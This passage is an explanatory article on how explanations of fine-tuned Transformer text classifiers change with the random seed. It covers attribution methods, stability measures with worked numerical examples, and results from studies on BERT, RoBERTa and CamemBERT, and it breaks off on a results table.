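# Why explanations of pretrained Transformer encoders can be unstable

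## What is being trained, and what is being explained?

A pretrained Transformer encoder is a neural network that has learned from a large body of unlabelled text to turn the pieces of a text into vectors (lists of numbers). BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, is the best-known example. RoBERTa is a later model with the same basic design, and CamemBERT is its French counterpart. To build a classifier, which sorts texts into categories, a developer must add a small output layer to the encoder and train the combination further on labelled examples. This step is called fine-tuning. These classifiers are far smaller than today's generative language models, but they are still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) lists them among the current families of models for quick, bounded decisions such as content moderation.

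A number called the seed determines the random choices made during fine-tuning. Two runs that differ only in the seed can produce classifiers with the same accuracy, but a researcher who works out which words decided a given prediction can get a different result for each classifier.

In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CamemBERT 200 times to tell news articles from opinion pieces, changing only the random seed. One test article reports on a socialist opposition's motion asking the government to act in coordination with the European Union. Three of the classifiers, which do not differ significantly in accuracy, correctly label it as news. The researchers computed a score for every word and shaded the text accordingly. For seeds 1 and 2, the shading falls mainly on punctuation, the conjunctions *que*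 and *et*, and the opening words of clauses. For seed 3, it falls on the political actors: the parties, the government and the European Union. Depending on which map they saw, a reader would conclude that the classifier relies on the punctuation and syntax of news prose or on the subject matter. The researchers chose this article as an illustration, so it shows only that explanations can diverge in this way. Measuring how much they usually diverge requires many texts and runs.

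### From a text to two scores

Before the sentence about the motion gets a label, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of rarer words. The encoder has a starting vector for each token in its vocabulary (30,000 tokens in BERT), to which it adds a vector for the token's position in the text. The base-size model in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has twelve layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens in the text, both before and after it. The last layer's vector for "parties" therefore carries information about the surrounding words, and would be different in an article about birthdays.

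The encoder acquired this ability by learning to predict missing tokens. Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens in a corpus of 3.3 billion words, hid most of them, and trained the encoder to recover the originals from the context on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one passage followed another in the source. Neither task involved distinguishing news from opinion.

The classification head turns the encoder's output into a prediction. In the original BERT design, a special marker precedes every text, and the marker's final vector, C, represents the whole text. The head is a matrix W with one row per class. Multiplying C by W gives one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. For two classes the head has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, compared with 110 million in the base-size model. Other heads are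 a little larger. The CamemBERT classifiers at UCLouvain have an additional layer in the head, while Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, averaged the token vectors and fed the average through a layer of 512 units. In each case the head is much smaller than the encoder, and it is the only part that starts with random weights.

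During fine-tuning, the training program runs labelled texts through the classifier in small batches. After each batch, it computes how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Bogaert and colleagues used 8,000 articles in batches of four and went through them twice, for a total of 4,000 adjustments. This fine-tuning takes minutes, whereas pretraining CamemBERT takes about two weeks on comparable equipment.

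In full fine-tuning, these adjustments change every weight, including the encoder's. With a frozen encoder, they change only the head, which still receives the vectors that the pretrained encoder produces. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, trained CamemBERT both ways for comparison. Zafar and colleagues trained either the head alone or the head and the last two encoder layers, depending on which their search for good settings selected. The two main bodies of evidence on unstable explanations therefore come from rather different training procedures, so a number from one does not transfer directly to the other.

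### What the seed controls

In the UCLouvain experiments the seed determines three things:

- the first weights of the classification head;
- the order of the training texts;
- dropout, a technique against overfitting that switches off randomly chosen neurons during training (10% of them, in the CamemBERT runs).

The encoder starts from the same pretrained weights in every run. The data, architecture, learning rate and number of passes over the data also stay the same. Any differences between two finished classifiers therefore come from the small head's random starting weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which randomly turns off some neurons during training. Zafar and colleagues describe an even narrower change, mentioning only new random starting weights for the head.

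Researchers knew from the beginning that the seed could affect accuracy. Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning the large version of BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets. They restarted it several times from the same pretrained weights, with reshuffled data and a new head, and kept the model that did best on held-out examples. This method can't help choose between runs that do equally well and differ only in their explanations.

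A developer cannot choose a good seed in advance. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a survey of work on near-equivalent models, classes the seed as an arbitrary choice, one whose effect on the final model is unknown until someone has trained and tested that model. Experience helps developers choose a sensible range for the learning rate, but it gives them no reason to prefer seed 17 to seed 18. Researchers usually publish their seed so that others can repeat the run, but that run is still only one of many possible runs.

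### How an attribution assigns scores to tokens

The shaded maps of the news article display attributions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution for a network F and an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) as a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x). The paper measures contributions relative to a baseline, an input that represents the absence of information. For text, the useful list has one number per token. Attribution methods differ in what they count as a contribution, and most of the evidence on Transformer encoders comes from five of them.

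Gradient saliency measures how much the output for the predicted class would change if a token's vector moved very slightly. The result is a gradient with as many components as the vector, so the researcher has to reduce it to a single score. Zafar and colleagues used its length, which measures the strength of a token's influence but not whether the token counts for or against the class. The method can also give an influential token a score of zero where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only reason the output is 1.

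SmoothGrad computes the same gradient several times, adding a little random noise to the input each time, and averages the results. The scores depend on how much noise is added. At the default setting, Zafar and colleagues got scores almost identical to plain saliency, so they also tried larger values.

Integrated gradients deals with the levelling-off problem by adding up gradients along the whole straight path from the baseline x′ to the actual input:

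aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), the entire change in output. For text, the baseline may be a sequence of zero vectors or, as in Zafar and colleagues' tests, the vector for an unknown word repeated at every position.

KernelSHAP needs no gradients. It replaces many subsets of the tokens with a neutral filler, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a weighted linear model to the results. The coefficients estimate each token's Shapley value, which is the change in the output when that token is added to the text, averaged over all possible orders of adding the tokens. The number of subsets doubles with each extra token, so in practice the method uses only a sample of them. Zafar and colleagues' setting gives 2,148 subsets for a 50-token text.

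Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the classifier's output backwards through the network. Each neuron passes its relevance to the neurons in the layer below that contributed to its activation, under rules that keep the total constant, until all of it reaches the input tokens. The UCLouvain group uses a 2021 version that Chefer, Gur and Wolf designed for Transformers, and merges the scores of word fragments so that each word has one value.

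### Three kinds of equality

The claim that two classifiers are equally good, or even "equivalent", can mean three things of very different strength.

Two classifiers with equal accuracy get the same share of test texts right, but not necessarily the same texts. If each is 95% accurate on 1,000 articles, each makes 50 errors. With two possible labels, they agree on every article if they make the same 50 errors, and disagree on 100 articles if their errors never overlap.

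Requiring equal predictions on a test set is stricter, because the labels have to match on every text. But the test set is still a finite list of texts, and only the most probable class for each text has to match, so probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for news both count as the label "news".

Sundararajan and colleagues call two models functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal on every input, which no test set can establish. Suppose the phrase "according to" and the name of a news agency always appeared together in the test articles. A classifier that depended only on the phrase and one that depended only on the name could produce identical outputs on all of these articles, but their outputs would differ on an article containing just one of the two. An attribution method could therefore correctly give these classifiers different scores.

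Researchers do not always distinguish these conditions. Zafar and colleagues compared pairs of classifiers with different starting heads and found that each pair agreed on 88% to 98% of test predictions. They called such pairs "almost functionally equivalent" and sometimes omitted the "almost". Under the 2017 definition, the pairs are not functionally equivalent, because they label 2% to 12% of the texts differently. This limits what the experiment can prove, because Sundararajan and colleagues require identical attributions only for functionally equivalent networks, a condition they call implementation invariance. Gradients and integrated gradients satisfy it by construction, so when either method gives two runs different scores, the runs must be computing different functions and the method still satisfies the condition. LRP, in the form Sundararajan and colleagues examined, does not satisfy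 it, so its scores can also reflect how a network arranges its computation internally.

The UCLouvain group works with weaker and more practical definitions. It calls models equivalent if their accuracies do not differ significantly. To check this, Bogaert and colleagues took the highest accuracy a and the lowest accuracy b in a group of models, the average p of the two, and the number n of test texts, and computed

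z = |a − b| / √(p(1 − p)/n)

They treated the models as equivalent if z stayed below 1.96. Their 200 runs ranged from 93.1% to 96.6% and failed the test as a group, but the 100 with the closest accuracies, from 95.0% to 95.7%, passed it comfortably. With 1,000 test texts and accuracies around 95%, the rule allows a gap of roughly 1.3 percentage points, and with 10,000 texts it would allow about 0.4. Equivalence in this sense therefore depends partly on the size of the test set. It means that there are no grounds to prefer one model on accuracy, but it doesn't show that the accuracies are the same.

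A text is compatible if all the models being compared give it the same label. (Bogaert and colleagues' 2023 paper uses the term "concordant".) Without this restriction, a study could compare one model's reasons for "news" with another's reasons for "opinion", which we would expect to differ. However, the more models a study includes, the fewer borderline texts remain, because a different label from just one model excludes a text. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert, 2026) keeps both definitions and applies them to RoBERTa as well as CamemBERT.

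Statisticians have a broader term for this, the Rashomon effect. Leo Breiman used it in 2001 to describe how many different models can fit the same data about equally well, naming it after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set consists of all models of a given kind whose performance lies within a small tolerance of the best. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish between predictive multiplicity, where models in the set give different predictions, and explanation multiplicity, where their explanations differ. Comparing equivalent models on compatible texts removes predictive multiplicity and leaves explanation multiplicity. *Explanation Sensitivity to the Training Randomness in Text Classification Transformers* (Bogaert, 2025) uses "Rashomon set" and "equivalent models" interchangeably, but one hundred fine-tuned classifiers are better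 understood as a sample from the set, because they all come from one encoder and one training procedure, and other good models may exist that this procedure would never reach.

### Training, text and method

Explanations can also vary for reasons unrelated to training, such as a change in the text. For instance, researchers often test a single trained model by replacing a word with a synonym and checking whether the scores of the other words stay the same.

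The explanation method is another source of variation. Sundararajan and colleagues show that two methods can disagree even on a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients credits the whole increase to the first number, while Shapley values credit half to each. They consider a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. Settings such as the baseline or the amount of noise add further variation, and some methods sample randomly, so two explanations of the same model and text may differ.

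To isolate the variation that training causes, which is the main concern here, a researcher has to hold the text and the method fixed. Much of LRP's appeal for the UCLouvain group is that it is deterministic, which is a separate matter from how well it reflects what a model computes. The same weights and the same text always give the same scores, so any difference between two runs must come from their weights. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, exclude written justifications by generative models because one model can justify an identical prediction differently each time. Of the methods Zafar and colleagues used, saliency and integrated gradients involve no random draws, but SmoothGrad and KernelSHAP do. Unless those draws were identical for both models, some of the disagreement under SmoothGrad and KernelSHAP may be sampling noise.

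## How is disagreement between explanations measured?

With the text and the attribution method held fixed, each run yields one list of scores. Stacking the lists gives a matrix with one row per run and one column per word. The UCLouvain group writes a(s,w) for the score that the run with seed s assigns to word w. Its matrices usually have 100 rows and anywhere from about 50 to more than 400 columns, but three rows and four columns are enough to show how the measures work. Suppose that three classifiers label the sentence "Ministers reject motion today" as news, with these scores:

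| | ministers | reject | motion | today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Run B | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Run C | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Runs A and C put most weight on "ministers", run B puts most weight on "reject", and no run gives "today" a weight above 1. This disagreement can count as mild or severe, depending on the measure.

### Shared top words

Jaccard@K% compares only the most important tokens. Take the top K% of tokens in each attribution, S₁ and S₂, and divide the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one of them:

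J = |S₁ ∩ S₂| / |S₁ ∪ S₂|

With K = 50, the top words are "ministers" and "reject" in run A, "reject" and "motion" in run B, and "ministers" and "motion" in run C. Each pair of runs shares one word out of three distinct words, so all three Jaccard values are 1/3.

Zafar and colleagues mainly compared the top 25% of tokens and repeated the comparison with the top 10%. In one example, two classifiers both label a film-review sentence about a "deftly wrought suspense yarn" as positive. The top 25% contains six tokens for each classifier, and only "at" and "yarn" appear in both sets, so the Jaccard value is 2/10, or 0.2. For another sentence, the value is 1 because the two classifiers have the same five top tokens, although in a different order.

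Interviews with practitioners give a practical reason to look only at the top words. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attributions at work. Of these, 21 called the set of top features the most critical piece of information, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. However, 18 also paid close attention to the order of the top features, and 19 to whether each one counted for or against the prediction, neither of which the Jaccard value takes into account.

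If two explanations each select k top tokens, the fraction they share is 2J/(1 + J), where J is their Jaccard value. A Jaccard value of 0.5 therefore means that two thirds of the top tokens are the same, though it is easy to misread as half. A value of 1/3 means that half are the same. Krishna and colleagues report the shared fraction directly and call it feature agreement, so the same pair of explanations would get 0.5 in a paper that uses Jaccard and 0.67 in one that uses feature agreement.

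Even random word rankings overlap somewhat. If two attributions each select a random quarter of the words in a long text, about a quarter of the first set will also be in the second, which gives a Jaccard value of 0.25/1.75 = 1/7, or about 0.14. For random tenths it is 1/19, or about 0.05, so the chance level depends on K. It is much higher in the four-word example, where two randomly chosen pairs of words have an average Jaccard value of 0.39. The three runs, at 0.33, agree on their top two words slightly less than random rankings would.

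Kuncheva's index corrects for chance. For two sets of k words from a text of n words, with s words in common, it is

(ns − k²) / (k(n − k))

Kuncheva's index is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. It is 0 for every pair in the example. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) describes Kuncheva's index and the Jaccard index as the most widely accepted measures for lists of top features. For the top quarter of a long text, a Jaccard value of 0.5 corresponds to 0.56 on Kuncheva's index, and 1/7 corresponds to 0. Whether a measure corrects for chance can matter a great deal. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compared several measures on all 16,384 possible pairs of subsets of seven features, and the one adjusted measure without a chance correction gave very different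 assessments from the others.

### Correlation between two runs

Pearson's correlation uses all the scores, including their sizes. Subtract each run's average score from its scores, multiply the results word by word, add them up, and divide by the amount of variation in the two runs:

r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)²)

Every run in the example has an average score of 2. The deviations are (2, 0, −1, −1) for run A and (2, −1, 0, −1) for run C. Their products add up to 5 and each run's squares add up to 6, so r = 5/6, or 0.83. The correlation is −0.17 between A and B and −0.50 between B and C. The Jaccard value was 1/3 for all three pairs, so no general formula can convert one measure into the other. Runs A and C correlate strongly because they give the same word a score of 4, which affects Pearson's r much more than their disagreement over second place.

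Some researchers prefer rank correlations such as Kendall's τ, which depend only on the order of the scores. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) argues against this with two made-up explanations for the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Both give "great" by far the highest score, 1.00 and 0.80, but they rank the other six words, which score between 0.01 and 0.06, in exactly opposite orders. Kendall's τ between the two explanations is −0.43, while Pearson's r is 0.99. The paper concludes that Pearson's r is the better measure because the order of the irrelevant words should not matter.

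This is convincing for that sentence, but the example also shows a weakness of Pearson's r. One dominant word can determine the result almost alone, so a value of 0.99 doesn't show whether two runs agree on anything else. The choice of measure also matters on real data. When Jukić and colleagues compared integrated gradients with a related method on film reviews, using a smaller version of BERT called DistilBERT, the average agreement was 0.29 by Kendall's τ and 0.55 by Pearson's r.

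The UCLouvain group's early work used a variant of pairwise correlation. Bogaert joined 50 explanations of a text end to end into one list, joined 50 others into a second, and correlated the two lists, repeating this for 10,000 different arrangements. If all runs have a similar average score and spread, the result is close to the average correlation between pairs of explanations.

### Signal and noise

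With many runs, a researcher may want to separate what they have in common from what varies. Bogaert and Standaert (2024), in *A Question on the Explainability of Large Language Models*, proposed three quantities for this. The signal S is the variance, across words, of the mean explanation. The noise N is the variance of each word's score across runs, averaged over the words. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is S/N:

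S = Var over words (mean over runs of a(s,w))

N = mean over words (Var over runs of a(s,w))

In the example, the mean explanation is (3, 2.33, 1.67, 1). The signal is its population variance (dividing by the number of values), which is 0.56. Across the runs, the scores for the four words have population variances of 2.00, 1.56, 0.22 and 0. The noise is the average of these, 0.94, so the SNR is 0.59.

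That figure is too high because the mean of a few runs is uneven partly by chance, and the formula counts the chance part as signal. Each row of the example has a variance of 1.5. If the three runs had an average correlation of zero, their mean would still have a variance of 1.5/3 = 0.50, leaving a noise of 1.00 and an SNR of 0.50. Almost all of the signal in the example therefore comes from having only three runs. With m such runs, the chance level of the SNR is 1/(m − 1), which falls to about 0.01 for 100 runs, so the bias is serious only in small experiments.

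The signal also depends on an assumption about what makes a good explanation. It is high when the mean explanation has sharp contrasts between words and low when it is flat. In their 2025 paper on stability metrics, Bogaert and colleagues point out that two sets of explanations can have the same disagreement between runs but different signals. Sharp contrasts may help a reader, but they are separate from stability.

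### Correlation with the mean explanation

The group's current measure correlates each run's explanation with the average explanation from the other runs, then takes the mean of these correlations. Bogaert interprets the result as a measure of how well the average explanation can stand in for the individual ones. For 100 runs, this method requires 100 correlations, whereas comparing every pair requires 4,950.

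For run A in the example, the average of the other two runs is (2.5, 2.5, 2, 1), and run A's correlation with that average is 0.67. The correlation is −0.35 for run B and 0.26 for run C, so the mean is 0.19. Leaving each run out of the average it is compared with is essential in a small sample. If the runs were included, the three correlations would be 0.91, 0.18 and 0.73, with a mean of 0.61. The 2025 paper used a ten-fold version, which compares 10% of the runs with the average of the other 90%. With 100 runs, this makes almost no difference.

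Correlations cannot exceed 1, so they bunch up near the top of the scale and their distribution is lopsided. To calculate a confidence interval, Bogaert and colleagues first apply the Fisher transformation to each correlation ρ:

F(ρ) = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

They then take the mean F̄ and the standard deviation σ of the transformed values, and convert the limits F̄ ± 2σ/√m back to the correlation scale with the inverse function, tanh. In the example, this gives a centre of 0.23, slightly above the plain average, and an interval from −0.41 to 0.72. Three runs are clearly too few to estimate the typical agreement precisely. A hundred runs with the same centre and spread would narrow the interval to between 0.12 and 0.34.

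A narrow interval means that the average is well estimated, but individual runs may still vary widely around it. The interval is also only approximate, because each run contributes to the averages used for the other runs, so the leave-one-out correlations are not independent. Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues (2019) describe the same problem in *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation*, since brain researchers use this method to test whether people listening to one story have similar brain activity. The problem is worse for pairwise correlations. Finally, the interval covers only one text, and another text may give a very different value.

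### Swaps, offsets and hidden groups

Bogaert and colleagues drew small artificial cases to find out where the SNR and the correlation break down. Two of their cases are easy to reproduce with numbers:

| Case | First run | Second run | SNR | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | (2, 3, 2, 3) | (2, 3, 2, 3) | infinite | 1 |
| Offset | (3, 4, 3, 4) | (1, 2, 1, 2) | 0.25 | 1 |
| Swapped | (3, 2, 3, 2) | (1, 4, 1, 4) | 0.25 | −1 |

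In the offset case, both runs rank the words the same way, but the first gives every word two points more. In the swapped case, the words with the highest scores in one run have the lowest in the other. The SNR is 0.25 in both cases, because the mean explanation is (2, 3, 2, 3) and each word's two scores lie one point above and below its mean. The correlation separates these two cases, but it cannot distinguish the offset case from two identical explanations. A measure of absolute distance would detect the offset. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023), for example, reports Euclidean distances alongside disagreement over top features and their signs.

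Missing a swap is more serious than missing an offset when the question is which words decided a prediction. A reader of a shaded map compares words with one another, and would draw opposite conclusions from the two swapped explanations. An offset leaves that comparison unchanged. This is a good reason to prefer the correlation, as the UCLouvain group does. However, an offset would matter to someone who wants to know whether a word's score exceeds a fixed threshold.

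Because noise is averaged over words, a moderate value can mean that every word's score varies a little or that one word's score varies a lot. In the four-word example, the average is 0.94, but the variance is 2.00 for "ministers" and zero for "today". Neither the average nor the correlation shows which word's score varies most. Bogaert and colleagues therefore recommend adding a box plot, a chart that shows the middle and spread of each word's scores across all runs. Box plots work well for a sentence or short paragraph but are hard to read for long articles.

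Groups of runs are harder to detect, because the correlation with the mean can be the same with or without them. If 100 runs split into two equal groups, with identical explanations within each group and no correlation between the groups, the correlation with the mean would be 0.70. It would also be 0.70 if there were no groups and every pair of runs correlated at 0.5. A developer could usefully present two explanations in the first case, but no similarly short list would represent the runs in the second. Bogaert looked for groups by plotting 100 explanations on a two-dimensional map and found no clear clusters, but describes this as a very small analysis.

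### Shorter explanations

An explanation that scores each of 400 words is hard to take in, so the UCLouvain group also studies k-word explanations, which keep the k highest scores and set the rest to zero. The two-word version of run A is (4, 2, 0, 0). A binary k-word explanation also replaces the k scores it keeps with ones, giving (1, 1, 0, 0).

The binary version connects the two families of measures. If two explanations each have k ones in a text of n words, their Pearson correlation equals Kuncheva's index, which measures the overlap of top words with a correction for chance.

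Researchers can use the correlation with the mean to choose k, the number of top words kept in an explanation, because it stays at 1 for identical explanations and near 0 for random ones, whatever k is. Signal and noise are unsuitable because the signal changes with k even if all runs give identical explanations, and the noise changes with k even if all the explanations are random. A researcher using them could wrongly conclude that a certain length is especially stable. For one text of 51 words, Bogaert and colleagues found that the correlation rose until k reached 7 and then levelled off. Keeping only the top one or two words can therefore make an explanation less stable, because small differences in score decide which words are kept.

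### Converting between measures

Correlation with the mean is normally higher than the correlation between pairs, because averaging removes much of what is peculiar to single runs. The size of the difference follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the scores of every run have the same variance σ², and that every pair of runs has the same positive correlation r. Compare one run with the average of n others:

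- The covariance between the run and the average is rσ².
- The variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.
- Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r).

As n grows, this approaches √r. A pairwise correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.58 with two other runs, 0.70 with 99, and 0.71 in the limit. Nastase and colleagues give the same conversion for brain data, from about 0.5 to about 0.71. If the runs also have equal average scores, the SNR for a large number of runs approaches r/(1 − r), which makes it possible to line up all three measures:

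| Correlation between pairs | Correlation with the mean (100 runs) | SNR (many runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 4 |

The figures from UCLouvain look inconsistent until they are converted to the pairwise scale. Bogaert's thesis gives an SNR of about 0.25 for fine-tuned CamemBERT, which becomes roughly 0.2. It also gives correlations between joined explanations of about 0.15 for one short text and 0.42 for another, which don't change. Loncour and colleagues found correlations with the mean of around 0.7 for one class of artificial sentences, which become roughly 0.5. Some variation is expected because the texts and tasks differ, but the gap between 0.42 and 0.7 comes mostly from the change of measure. The square of the correlation with the mean is also easier to interpret. At a correlation of 0.7, the average explanation accounts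 for about half of the variance in a typical run's scores.

These conversions are approximate because real runs differ in variance and some pairs agree better than others. A run with unusually large scores also has more influence on the average. The table does not cover Jaccard values, so Zafar and colleagues' results for the top quarter of tokens have no exact equivalent on the correlation scale. Those results can instead be compared with 1/7, the value for random rankings, or with the additional baseline in their experiments, which is the overlap with a classifier whose head is untrained.

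Newer papers have added other scales. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compares seeds using the Jensen–Shannon distance between distributions, where a higher number means less agreement. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) counts how often two neighbouring tokens change places in the ranking. Across five fine-tunings of DistilBERT on film-review sentences, 14.5% of neighbouring pairs were unstable. Across ten variants made by adding small random changes to the model's attention weights, the figure was 88%. Two results on the same scale are therefore comparable only if the models were produced in the same way.

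## How much do attributions differ between equally accurate models?

On average, two runs share between half and nine tenths of their most important tokens. Agreement over the full list of scores varies more, from a correlation of about 0.15 in one study to 0.91 in another. Part of that spread reflects real differences between texts and encoders, and part comes from how researchers set up the comparison.

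### Two classifiers for each encoder

Zafar and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, in 2021. They used BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa. The last two are distilled models, which means that their developers trained a smaller network to imitate a larger one. Each encoder had four tasks:

- labelling financial news headlines as positive, negative or neutral (4,846 texts);
- labelling single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (9,613 texts);
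- labelling whole film reviews from the IMDB website as positive or negative (50,000 texts);
- working out a person's profession from a short biography, with 28 professions to choose from (397,907 texts).

For each of the 16 combinations, the researchers searched for good training settings and trained a classifier, with accuracies ranging from 82% to 95%. They then trained a second classifier with the same settings but different random starting weights in the head. From a random sample of up to 1,000 test texts, they took those that both classifiers labeled the same way and compared the two classifiers' top 25% of tokens.

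The mean Jaccard@25% over all 16 combinations was 0.68 for saliency, 0.67 for SmoothGrad, 0.56 for integrated gradients and 0.65 for KernelSHAP. In other words, the two classifiers shared roughly 70% to 80% of their top tokens. That is well above the 0.14 expected from random rankings, but a reader who saw both explanations would still find that one in every four or five highlighted tokens had changed. Averaging over the four tasks shows how much the encoder matters:

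| | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Integrated gradients vary most. For RoBERTa on financial headlines, their overlap is 0.35, and the two classifiers share about half of their top tokens. For DistilBERT on IMDB reviews, the overlap is 0.82, and the classifiers share about nine tenths.

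Attributions tend to overlap more for the distilled encoders. DistilBERT has higher overlap than BERT for every task and method, and DistilRoBERTa has higher overlap than RoBERTa in 12 of 16 cases. One possible reason is that distilled models have half as many layers. Another is that the search for training settings included both training the last two encoder layers and training none. The paper doesn't list which option each combination used, so some encoders may have had higher overlap simply because they stayed frozen.

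Each of the 16 combinations also uses only one pair of classifiers. A different pair might give a different overlap, so small gaps between the figures mean little. For KernelSHAP, sampling noise, which *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) also describes, probably makes the measured agreement somewhat lower than the true agreement.

### A classifier with a random head

The attributions of two classifiers can also overlap heavily because both start from the same pretrained encoder, and some tokens may strongly influence its output whatever the head has learned. To check this, Zafar and colleagues took the first trained classifier, kept its encoder, and replaced the weights of its head with random numbers. If attributions mainly reflected what the classifier had learned, they should overlap far more between two trained classifiers than between a trained classifier and one with a random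 head.

| | Two trained classifiers | Trained and random head | Combinations where the two differ by 0.10 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.69 | 14 of 16 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 | 12 of 16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 | 7 of 16 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0 of 16 |

Only KernelSHAP shows the expected pattern clearly. For saliency, a random head makes no difference on average. Comparing the top 10% of tokens instead of the top 25% gives similar counts (13, 11, 6 and 0). For one sentence about a fall in Nokia's share price, the top 25% under saliency is the same eight tokens for both classifiers: a comma, a full stop, "down", "Friday", "shares", "euros", "Nokia" and "hit". Only "down" is obviously connected to negative sentiment.

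For the gradient methods, much of the agreement between trained classifiers may therefore come from the shared encoder. But the test can't show how much of it comes from pretraining, because the classifier with the random head kept the first classifier's encoder, including any layers that fine-tuning had changed. Its accuracy suggests that this mattered. With DistilBERT on IMDB reviews, the random head was right only 20% of the time, whereas guessing between two equally common labels would be right about half the time. Swapping its labels would have given 80% accuracy, so the encoder was evidently already separating positive reviews from negative ones. The comparison also favours the random head, because it has the same encoder as the first classifier, while the second trained classifier may have different weights in the last two encoder layers.

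KernelSHAP's low overlap with the random head may also be partly because the researchers compared only texts that both classifiers gave the same label. If the random head has its labels swapped, it usually gives the opposite label to the trained classifier, and these texts are the exceptions. A word such as "wonderful" could then count towards the label in the trained classifier and against it in the other. KernelSHAP scores have a sign, so the word would be near the top of one ranking and near the bottom of the other. The gradient scores in this experiment measure only the strength of a token's influence, so "wonderful" could be near the top of both.

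One case, DistilRoBERTa on film-review sentences, fits this account. Its random head happened to be right 80% of the time and had a KernelSHAP overlap of 0.33 with the trained classifier, compared with 0.14 to 0.23 for the other three encoders. However, the two trained DistilRoBERTa classifiers had an overlap of 0.62 with each other, so the sign explains at most part of the gap.

Some of the figures for random heads are also fragile. On the biographies, the random heads were right only 1% to 3% of the time, so probably very few of the sampled texts had the same label from both classifiers. With RoBERTa on IMDB reviews, the random head seems to have given every review the same label, because removing tokens almost never changed its prediction. The KernelSHAP overlap for this combination is 0.85, while the average of the other 15 is 0.25. (The paper's appendix attributes this problem to DistilBERT,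 but the unusual numbers are in the RoBERTa column.)

Zafar and colleagues also measured what they call infidelity, the percentage of tokens that must be removed, most important first, before the predicted label changes. A lower percentage means the attribution better identifies the tokens the prediction depends on. For BERT on film-review sentences, KernelSHAP's infidelity was 22% with the trained head, compared with 61% when tokens were removed in random order. With the random head, the figures were 26% and 49%.

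The researchers counted this as a failed test because the method still did much better than chance on a classifier with an untrained head. But a random head computes a definite function of the text, and a good method should be able to find the tokens that affect it. The result does support their advice to compare any fidelity score with the score for an untrained model. A good score alone doesn't show that the highlighted words reflect anything learned from the labelled examples.

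### Two hundred runs of one classifier

Measuring how explanations vary across runs takes more than one pair of runs. Bogaert and colleagues published a study of 200 CamemBERT runs in 2023, and in English in 2024. They selected groups of models with similar accuracy and used LRP to explain the models' predictions for two news texts of 49 and 51 tokens.

The table gives the correlation between explanations for each group of models. The "closest" groups contain the models with the most similar accuracies, and the "most accurate" groups contain those with the highest accuracies. A p-value is the probability of finding a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference in accuracy. The recomputed values come from applying the study's formula to the accuracies in the table, with 1,000 test articles.

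| Models | Accuracy (%) | Printed p-value | Recomputed p-value | Correlation, text 1 | Correlation, text 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 93.1–96.6 | 0.0000003 | 0.0000003 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 150 closest | 94.5–95.9 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 150 most accurate | 95.0–96.6 | 0.086 | 0.006 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 100 closest | 95.0–95.7 | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 100 most accurate | 95.4–96.6 | 0.323 | 0.026 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
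| 50 closest | 95.3–95.6 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
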